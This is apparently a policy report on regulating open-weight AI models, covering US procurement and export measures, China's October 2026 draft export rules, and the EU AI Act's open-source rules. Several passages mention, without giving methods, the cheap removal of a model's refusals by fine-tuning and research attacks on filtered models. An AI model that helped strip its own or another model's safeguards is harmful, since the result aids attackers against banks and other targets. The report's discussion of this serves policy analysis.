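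| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Models from ten named Chinese companies and their derivatives, in the Defense Department | Not law as of October 15 |

The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes the first bill, and Zhou describes the other two. Section 1651 addresses renaming in the most detail. It would count a model as a derivative if its weights or training outputs came substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging with other models, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

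That definition closes an obvious loophole, but it could apply very broadly. If an American developer trained a new model partly on answers from Qwen, the Defense Department might be unable to buy it, even though the model contains none of Qwen's weights. Many such cases would depend on how "substantially" is interpreted, and a developer may not know where all of its training data came from.

### The Entity List

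The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology. Some members of Congress want to use it against companies that distill American models. It is a familiar tool for restricting chip sales, but it doesn't restrict the weights Americans download from a listed company, because it only limits what Americans send to that company.

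Zhipu was already on the U.S. Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, but this did not stop it from finishing the model or stop Americans from downloading it. The listing may have made Zhipu's computing more expensive, and may have delayed GLM-5.3 or made it worse, but nobody can measure that from the release alone. The listing has little immediate effect on lawful users in the United States, although anyone who works with Zhipu has to be careful about sending it technology.

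A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would go further by having the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider adding them to the Commerce list and sanctioning them under emergency economic powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee supported it unanimously in April, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Zhou found that the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation as of mid-October.

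Financial sanctions could stop American companies from paying a Chinese developer for API access, technical support or a commercial licence. They would have less effect on someone who has already downloaded free model weights and doesn't need further contact with the developer.

The House committees also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If that is accurate, the government could restrict those sales far more easily than it could find copies of a published model, but the restriction would again affect only future models.

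### Model hosts and cloud companies

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they target something else that users need. Export law exempts the published file itself, so the obvious targets are chips, rented computing and the sites that distribute the file.

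GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, or about 377 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights in memory therefore requires at least six H200s for the larger version and at least three for the compressed one, and running the model requires some additional memory.

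Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models, because developers train leading models on many thousands of chips. Running an existing model takes only a handful, which is more than most hobbyists have but so few that export controls are unlikely to prevent it. Many criminals won't buy chips at all, since they can rent them by the hour.

What a cloud company can do depends on what it rents out. If it offers GLM-5.3 as a ready-made service, it knows which customers use the model and could withdraw it within a day. If it rents out bare machines, it usually sees a customer's name, payment method and amount of computing, but not their files. To keep particular weights off those machines, it would have to inspect disks or memory, which would also expose other data, such as a hospital's patient records.

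Requiring cloud companies to verify customers' identities and respond quickly to reports of attacks would burden lawful users much less. It would also help no matter which model an attacker had loaded. Attackers could still use stolen accounts or a cloud company in a country that does not cooperate.

A model host such as Hugging Face can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so this check misses fine-tuned and compressed versions. Hugging Face could find most of the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 through their descriptions, but only because the uploaders had no reason to disguise them.

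The US government has not required hosts or cloud companies to remove Chinese weights, and the main House recommendations do not include such a requirement. Hosts can still act under their own rules, as several have done with image generators.

### What removing image models achieved

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face. Others soon posted a mirror on the same site, so programs that relied on the old page needed only a new address.

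In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the appearance of real people. Many users had used these models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The models are mostly small add-ons to a general image generator, so people can easily copy thousands of them. By July, according to 404 Media, users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

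After the removal, someone who wanted fake images of a neighbour or a celebrity could no longer find these models in Civitai's searchable catalogue, which had included sample pictures. But an organised group preserved much of the collection in about two months, and the removal did not affect copies on private computers. Civitai's ban also shows that payment companies can restrict the distribution of models, at least through a site that needs to charge its users.

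The UK has tried to act against private copies. Its Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. Police could use it against someone who keeps such a model at home, where a host can't remove it. They would still have to find the person, and it is too early to know how often they will. In November 2025, the government also proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can generate such images, because testers could otherwise break the law.

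The British offence depends on what a tool is for. That test works for a model adapted to produce abuse images, which has no legitimate purpose. But GLM-5.3 is a general model that companies use for programming and defenders use to find security flaws. Even a version without refusals has legitimate users, because security firms need to write exploits for authorised tests. A similar law for hacking would therefore have to depend on how a seller advertises a modified model or what its owner plans to do with it. It could cover someone who sells an attack tool to criminals, but it would be a poor basis for removing GLM-5.3 itself.

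### Who can enforce a licence

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and a user who breaks its terms may be infringing copyright or breaching a contract. Normally only the owner of the rights can sue, which for a Chinese model is the Chinese developer, so the US government cannot use the licence to serve American policy.

Licences matter to companies that use the models openly. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company like Airbnb would probably comply, because it has assets to lose and its use is easy to discover. Older versions would usually stay under the terms that applied when people downloaded them, so a company that dislikes the new terms can keep using its old model without the improvements.

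A developer could also ban cyberattacks in its licence and sue violators. But it would have to identify the attacker and prove which model they used, and a copyright claim won't deter someone who is already breaking into banks. The committees are more concerned that the licences will make American companies pay for models they adopted because the models were free, which is a good reason to read the terms before building a product on a model.

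### Could a ban work?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's ability to control the technology it relies on). Whether a ban is feasible depends on exactly what the law forbids.

A ban on commercial use would be the easiest to enforce. Companies have auditors, employees who may report them and outsiders who study their products, as happened with Anysphere. Most large companies would stop using the models without waiting for an inspection. A ban on distribution would remove the files from American hosts and the ready-made services from American clouds, but copies elsewhere would remain. A ban on possession would be the broadest and the hardest to enforce, because the government would have to search private computers for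 a file that people can rename and compress. It would also raise the same free-speech problems as any restriction on published material.

Nearly all of the burden of a ban would fall on lawful users. Airbnb would have to replace models that handle hundreds of thousands of cases and exchanges a day, and DoorDash would have up to six months of work on some systems. Smaller companies might not know that a product they bought contained a banned model. Researchers would be unable to examine the models that worry the government most, unless the law exempted them. The China FIREWALL Act, which covers only federal agencies, already includes exceptions for national security and security research.

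The effect on sovereignty is harder to predict. The US could reasonably say that it is reducing its own dependence on China. But if a ban also applied to American cloud companies' customers abroad, a German manufacturer could lose access to its model because of a decision in Washington. The June order against Anthropic had already given foreign customers a reason to want models that no American official can switch off, and a broad ban would also give them a reason to avoid American clouds.

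According to Zhou, the US had not broadly banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market as of mid-October. A narrow rule for systems that could endanger lives, such as the controls of a power station, would be easier to defend than a general ban. Regulators already know who owns these systems, and the owners already have to accept inspections and can plan a replacement before the deadline.

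### Paying for an alternative

People use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best hosted ones. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation therefore also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

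The government could support competitors to Chinese models by paying for computing, sharing data or promising to buy the results. Lawful users could keep using Chinese models and would lose only what they pay as taxpayers. But the money might produce a model that is already behind when it comes out. The American open-weight initiative is still only a recommendation.

American companies have started releasing open-weight models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes them. Nvidia can profit from these models without charging for them, because people who run them buy chips. Reflection released a model called Beam in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each calculation, which makes it cheaper to run. Meta published Muse Spark Open later that month, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

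An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could download it too. If the government paid for an open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 and its developer published it without good testing, the programme would worsen one of the two problems that worry Congress. Public money should therefore come with conditions, such as testing a version fine-tuned for harm before publishing the weights.

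### Five users of the same weights

Suppose five people or organisations obtain GLM-5.3 in September 2026. A bank uses it through a ready-made service from an American cloud company. A start-up rents chips by the hour and loads its own copy. A manufacturer buys a coding assistant called Falcon, unaware that the seller built it by fine-tuning GLM-5.3. A university researcher studies the model's safeguards on the university's computers. An acquaintance gives a criminal abroad a compressed copy that no longer refuses requests, and the criminal runs it on privately owned machines.

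The table shows whom each measure would reach if the government adopted it and applied it to GLM-5.3.

| Measure | Bank | Start-up | Falcon's customer | Researcher | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes | If it keeps records | If the seller tells the truth | If the university asks | No |
| Federal procurement ban | Government work only | Government work only | Government work, if derivatives count | Possibly, on federal contracts | No |
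| Entity List | No | No | No | No | No |
| Removal by hosts | No | New downloads only | No | New downloads only | No |
| Duties on clouds | Yes | Identity checks | If the seller uses a covered cloud | No | No |
| Licence enforcement | If its terms cover the bank | If its terms cover the start-up | Through the seller | Unlikely | No |
| General ban | Yes | Yes, if someone notices | Once someone identifies the model | Yes, unless exempt | No |
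| American alternative | Can switch | Can switch | Seller can switch | Can study both | Can misuse both |
| Faster patching | Protects it | Protects it | Protects it | Protects the university | Leaves fewer targets |

The bank is the easiest to reach and probably the least dangerous. Its cloud company could replace GLM-5.3 with another model, and the bank would mainly have to test that its own software still worked. The start-up could keep running its copy even after every American host had deleted the file. It might still give up the model if it hoped to sell to a federal agency or if a large customer asked for a bill of materials.

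If the seller discloses where the model came from, Falcon's customer, the manufacturer, can check it for known flaws and decide whether to keep it. If the seller doesn't, the manufacturer may comply with every rule it knows about and still run a prohibited model. Penalties should therefore fall mainly on a seller that conceals the model's origin, since the buyer has no practical way to check it.

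A careless ban on these models would hurt researchers most. Anthropic needed the weights of GLM-5.3 to find out how cheaply someone could remove its refusals, and a ban that stopped such work would leave officials with less evidence about the next model.

None of the rules about GLM-5.3 affects a criminal who already has a copy. Police can still arrest the criminal for breaking into computers, under laws that apply whatever tool was used, if the country where the criminal is located cooperates. Until an arrest is made, a bank's best protection is to install the next security update before the criminal can use the model to work out which flaws the update fixes.

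## China's draft export rules for weights and for API access

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export rules that would give officials a legal way to intervene before a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. The US government can do little about Chinese weights once they are public. The draft would control transfers of the most capable models abroad, but foreign customers could still use them through an API. Publishing the weights of such a model would count as an export, though the ministries promise to license it almost automatically.

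### Which entries could cover a model's weights

The draft revises a technology catalogue that the ministries have updated several times since 2001. Chinese companies may not export a technology in the prohibited category and need a licence to export one in the restricted category. The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

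Xinhua names the two entries on hacking, and 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists those on sensitive data and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives the size and performance thresholds.

| AI entry | Category | Weights it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and mutating malicious code | Prohibited | A model built to write or disguise malware |
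| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Any such model, since weights can retain training data |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence and core government work | Prohibited | The model inside the agent |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted | A model adapted to find software flaws |
| Large-model technology above certain thresholds | Restricted | Many of the leading general models |

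"Core data" is the most sensitive class in China's Data Security Law and covers data that concerns national security or the foundations of the economy.

A general model would fall under the last entry if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, or ranked in the global top ten in certain assessments. The size test is the easiest to apply, but it is a poor guide to hacking ability. It would cover Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but not GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which has 753 billion. GLM-5.3 might still qualify under one of the other tests.

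The computing test may cover few Chinese models for now. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many recent models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A model that uses 23 billion, as Reflection's Beam does, would have to train on more than 700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. That is many times more than the training sets that developers have disclosed.

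The top-ten test is harder to apply, because the draft does not identify the rankings, which could measure performance, use or efficiency. A developer also can't know a new model's rank before releasing it. If a developer published the weights of a model below the other two thresholds and the model then entered a top ten, the draft would exempt the weights because they would already be in the public domain.

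It is unclear from the names of the two hacking entries whether they cover a general model that happens to hack well. If officials read the malicious-code entry broadly, a Chinese developer could not publish the next GLM at all. A narrow reading would cover only tools built for the purpose. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters, in answers 凤凰网 carried in full, that most of the listed technologies have specific technical criteria. This makes the narrow reading more likely, but a developer would want confirmation before publishing.

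### Using a model abroad and moving it abroad

Under the spokesperson's test, an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If the bank sends requests to the developer's API, no large-model technology is exported, and the same applies to websites, apps and software sold as an online service. If the developer installs the model on the bank's servers, the developer needs a licence. If the developer installs it in its own cloud in Germany, it may qualify for an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

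These rules mostly depend on whether the developer keeps control of the weights, regardless of where the servers are. The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which fits less well because these versions give foreign users the weights directly. This exemption is easy to defend for a small model on a phone but harder to defend for a compressed version of a leading model on a powerful workstation, so a lot depends on what "lightweight" means.

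It is also unclear whether the rules cover training or running models on servers rented abroad from foreign companies. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on this, according to EconoTimes, which cites Reuters. The weights would leave China, but only the Chinese company would have the right to use them. US chip controls make computing scarce in China, so applying the rules to these servers could hurt the laboratories.

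The API exemption does not address misuse. A criminal abroad could ask a hosted Chinese model for an exploit without this counting as an export of large-model technology, and a competitor could distill the model. The developer's filters and account checks would have to stop both. However, the spokesperson described the exemption only for models in the restricted category, so it may not cover API access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data.

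### Publishing weights as an export

The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences. The draft therefore treats publishing a restricted model's weights as an export. The ministry describes the intended procedure as 即报即出, which roughly means that the export goes ahead once the developer files.

Both ministries exclude from the draft controls AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that the controls leave out models whose developers have already open-sourced them, while future releases can get an automatic licence. Kimi K3 is thus outside the draft despite its size, and so is GLM-5.3. A successor to either might need a licence before its weights are published, but not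 afterwards.

Officials' only opportunity to intervene would come before publication, while the developer still had the only copy of the weights. If they license every filing within hours, they will learn what is about to be released but have no time to test it. The White House framework allows up to 30 days for government testing, though it exempts American open-weight models. Neither the Chinese announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention a safety test before publication. But once developers are used to filing, officials could delay a particular licence or tighten the conditions without creating a new procedure.

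Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited category at all, so an automatic licence would presumably not be available for them. If so, a developer that trained a model on core data could never publish its weights. This is an inference from how the catalogue works, because the spokesperson did not address this case.

### Registration since October 16

The licensing rules are a proposal, but a duty to register exports took effect on the day the ministries published the draft. Until the final catalogue is in force, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website before exporting a listed technology. 商务部 gives four situations in which this applies:

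1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry tells it to register for some other reason.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. Exports that had started but not finished by October 16 are included.

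The list does not mention publishing weights. An open licence that allows worldwide use of a model could count as licensing it for use abroad, but the form suits such a release poorly because a public download has no particular recipient and usually no price. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. It cites an October 22 announcement by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

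The announcement requires companies to register but not to wait for permission, although the article calls the registration an approval. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration changed nothing for them. Its main value may have been to signal to other developers that open releases could continue.

The catalogue was still a draft at the end of October, and the ministries took public comments until November 15. They have not given a date for the final version. The registration duty has no end date of its own.

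### The talks in July

Officials had considered harsher measures during the summer. Reuters reported on July 7 that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks included unreleased models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the limits might have applied to both closed and open weights. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups.

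FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the talks mirrored the US order on Anthropic's models, which had ended a week earlier. It attributes the talks to growing concern about the hacking abilities of Chinese AI.

A three-tier proposal circulated at the same time. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, traces it to Chen Bing, a Nankai University professor who presented it in May at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Under Chen's scheme, developers would file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology at the core of national security would normally not be open-sourced.

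Yuyuan Tantian explained similar ideas to a general audience in late July, which suggests some official interest. But Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stressed that officials had decided nothing and that the tiers were one unofficial proposal.

The October draft similarly divides technologies into free, restricted and prohibited, but it is much less strict on open weights. Chen would have required a security assessment before a frontier model's release, whereas the draft would give the developer an automatic licence.

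### Why Beijing wants open models

On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to use a "rare, historic opportunity" to support open-source AI. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a think tank in Washington. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech.

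Cheung and Wang connect the support for open models to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. If developers around the world improve a published model, China gets some of the benefit without buying more chips. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights they have, which makes Nvidia's products easier to replace.

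Security is another reason, because a ministry or army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no supplier can switch it off. Diplomacy is also a motive. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up to help developing countries with AI. The commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese technology. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt open Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

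Companies also objected to strict limits. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that a Chinese company had to publish its models to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing a model had little effect on national security, since most people lack the computing power to run one at a dangerous scale and the United States already has better models. That argument looks weaker since the release of GLM-5.3, which an attacker can run on a few rented chips.

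The draft only partly addresses the first objection. It protects both public weights and API sales, but supplying a foreign company with a private copy of an unpublished model would require a licence. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft.

Some developers have withheld the weights of their best models by choice. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Alibaba resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8, but asked companies that host them for a share of revenue.

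### Is Beijing closing the door?

Cheung and Wang, writing two months before the draft, expected tiers. They saw open weights as a calculated strategy that security concerns had not yet changed. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, was more cautious. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he argued that Xi had endorsed both openness and control and that officials had not yet decided how to balance them. He noted that Xi's phrase about "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed, so the speech was weaker evidence of a new commitment than many people thought.

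Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead officials to restrict open releases, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He found it more plausible that they would act after a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen. Even then, officials might require changes to the training data or stronger refusals instead of banning open releases. Chinese models also trail the best American ones, so Chinese officials can expect to see new dangers in American models first.

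One of his questions was whether Beijing would accept the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. Eleven days after his article appeared, Zhipu published GLM-5.3, and the government did not stop it. The draft came out seven weeks later and included entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery. Officials may have been reacting to GLM-5.3, but they had been discussing controls since June, and the ministry's explanation does not mention the model.

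After the draft came out, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described it in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The ministry says open releases would continue almost without delay, but the draft would for the first time give officials a routine way to block them. This fits Webster's view that Beijing has not settled the question and supports Cheung and Wang's prediction of tiers.

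The earlier CNAS article warns that if officials choose poor criteria for restricting models, a dangerous model can pass them and spread worldwide. The 2-trillion-parameter test might allow this, since it would cover Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which is better at writing exploits.

### The opposite choice in Washington

China's draft export rules apply to model weights, including those a developer is about to publish, but exempt access to hosted models. By contrast, the US government restricted foreign access to two hosted models in June, while its export rules exempted published weights.

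| Action | China's draft | US practice |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | No licence for restricted models | Licence required for two Claude models, June 12–30 |
| A developer installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Licence for restricted models | The AI Diffusion Rule would have required one for some closed models, but BIS doesn't enforce it |
| A developer publishes weights | Automatic licence for restricted models | Exempt |
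| Someone shares weights that are already public | Exempt | Exempt |

China's draft is closer to the abandoned Diffusion Rule than to the letter Anthropic received. The draft and the rule both control the movement of weights and use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS chose computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. China's draft also uses a model's size and rankings, so it could cover models that needed less computing power to train.

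Part of the difference has a documented explanation. The Commerce Department wanted to keep foreign users from getting hacking help from Claude. Keeping the weights in the United States would not have prevented that, so the department had to stop Claude's answers from reaching those users. The American exemption exists partly because of the First Amendment, and China's government faces no comparable limit on its power to stop a publication.

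It is less clear what Beijing wants to protect. The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from spreading out of control, and its main example is malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. That explains the two hacking entries but not why anyone abroad may use a restricted model through an API. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan making a similar point, that the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

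The registration rule supports this reading. Three of its four triggers concern ownership, licensing and foreign takeovers, which matter far more for keeping an industry at home than for stopping criminals from using a model. The reading is still an inference, because the ministry presents the rules as a security measure and describes the revision as routine.

The claim that Beijing exempted APIs because of what happened to Anthropic is even more speculative. Lawfare argues that the June order damaged trust among AI users around the world and that this will be hard to repair. Chinese developers would gain customers if foreigners believed that Beijing would not cut off their access in the same way, and the ministry emphasises that its rules should be predictable. But no Chinese official has given this as a reason, and the exemption would make commercial sense even without the American order.

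## The EU AI Act's rules for open-source models

Unlike China's draft, which treats a developer that publishes weights as an exporter, the European Union's AI Act treats it as a company putting a product on the market. This applies even if the download is free and the developer has no office in Europe. The Act became law in August 2024 and covers many kinds of AI, including general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A developer that releases a general-purpose model as open source has less paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable.

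The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this part of the Act, which it enforces through its AI Office. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 computing operations and the model can produce language, or images or video from text. A developer places such a model on the market by opening an API to European customers or by uploading the weights to a public repository. The developer, rather than the site that stores the file, is then the model's "provider" and has the legal duties.

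### What an open-source release escapes

Article 53 of the Act gives providers four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training material.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. An open-source release exempts the provider from this duty and from the first two duties.

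The reasoning is that anyone can examine an openly published model, so official documentation adds less. But nobody can work out from the weights which books and websites a developer used. Open-source providers therefore still have to publish the summary of their training data and have a copyright policy that respects copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, so the summary may be the only account of it that outsiders get.

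The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. According to Recital 104 of the Act, transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model. The exemption exists because published information can replace some official paperwork, but publishing that information doesn't reduce a model's ability to write exploits.

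### What counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and architecture, and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The guidelines give examples of what the Commission would accept.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer or share changes under the same terms | Yes |
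| Users may not use the model in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the limit is proportionate and objective |
| Users must verify their identity before downloading | Yes, if the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country |
| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
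| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
| Commercial users must pay | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own site, with a fee or advertisements | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than security | No |

Some well-known open-weight models fail this test. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which closely matches one of the Commission's examples. The new Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate would fail for the same reason. Qwen 3.8 would probably fail too, because Alibaba asks for a share of revenue from companies that host it. Providers can still legally release models that fail the test, but they have to do the same paperwork as developers of hosted models, which a company of Meta's size can easily manage.

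A provider that gates downloads can check who its users are and still qualify for the exemption, but only if its licence lets each of them pass the file on. The provider therefore can't forbid the kind of sharing that defeated Meta's application process for LLaMA.

### Counting training operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a language model, the main training run takes roughly:

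**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, counting only the active ones gives a better estimate.

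Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens.

- With 50 billion active parameters, training takes 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.
- With 100 billion active parameters, it takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above it.

Reflection's Beam, with its 23 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold only after about 72 trillion tokens.

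Besides the main training run, providers must count the computing they used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including any answers they threw away. Another 4 × 10^24 operations of this kind would bring the smaller model up to the threshold. But providers don't have to count the training of a model they distilled, so a developer can gain some of a much larger model's abilities while its own total stays low.

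Providers make these estimates themselves, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^24 for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest its classification by arguing that the model is not among the most capable, but not by arguing that safeguards make it safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most capable models. Designation could be important for models like GLM-5.3, which gained much of its hacking ability in post-training, if their training compute turned out to be below 10^25 floating-point operations.

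A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Providers plan their computing in advance, so the guidelines expect them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. The Commission could therefore hear about an open-weight model months before anyone can download it. But the provider is not asking for approval and does not have to wait for an answer.

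### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies modify open-weight models, and the Commission did not want to give all of them a provider's duties. It considers a company the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

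For the two models above, the limits are 2 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations. If the firm trains all the active parameters, it reaches the limit for either model after about 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of the original 20 trillion. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records will use a tiny fraction of that.

If the firm doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the smaller model, the second figure is 60 times lower than the limit based on its actual training compute, and a firm would reach it after only about 110 billion tokens. Developers that keep their training figures secret can therefore create legal duties for the firms that build on their models.

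A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the firm takes on the additional duties. A firm can also raise a smaller model above the 10^25 threshold, for example by adding 4.5 × 10^24 operations to the model that took 6 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25.

Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result would almost never count as a provider under the one-third test, even though this is the modification that worries safety researchers most and it can make the model much more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million tokens to attack its filtered models. Fine-tuning the larger model on that much text would take about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, or 0.0015% of the compute used to train it originally.

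The Commission justifies the test by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of small ones, and should consider the removal of refusals in its assessment before it publishes the weights.

### What the safety duties require

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed safety and security measures. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is the simplest way for a provider to show compliance with the Act.

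| Duty | What a publisher of weights can do | What requires a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model before release, including copies fine-tuned for harm, and repeat the tests as tools improve | Correct the model for every user if a later test finds a danger |
| Reducing risks | Filter training data, train the model to refuse, delay publication | Filter requests, vet users, return to an earlier version |
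| Incident reporting | Report what it learns from users, model hosts and the press | Find incidents in its own logs |
| Security of weights | Protect them until publication | Protect them after release |
| Monitoring after release | Follow public forums and modified versions, make agreements with cloud companies | See how all customers use the model |

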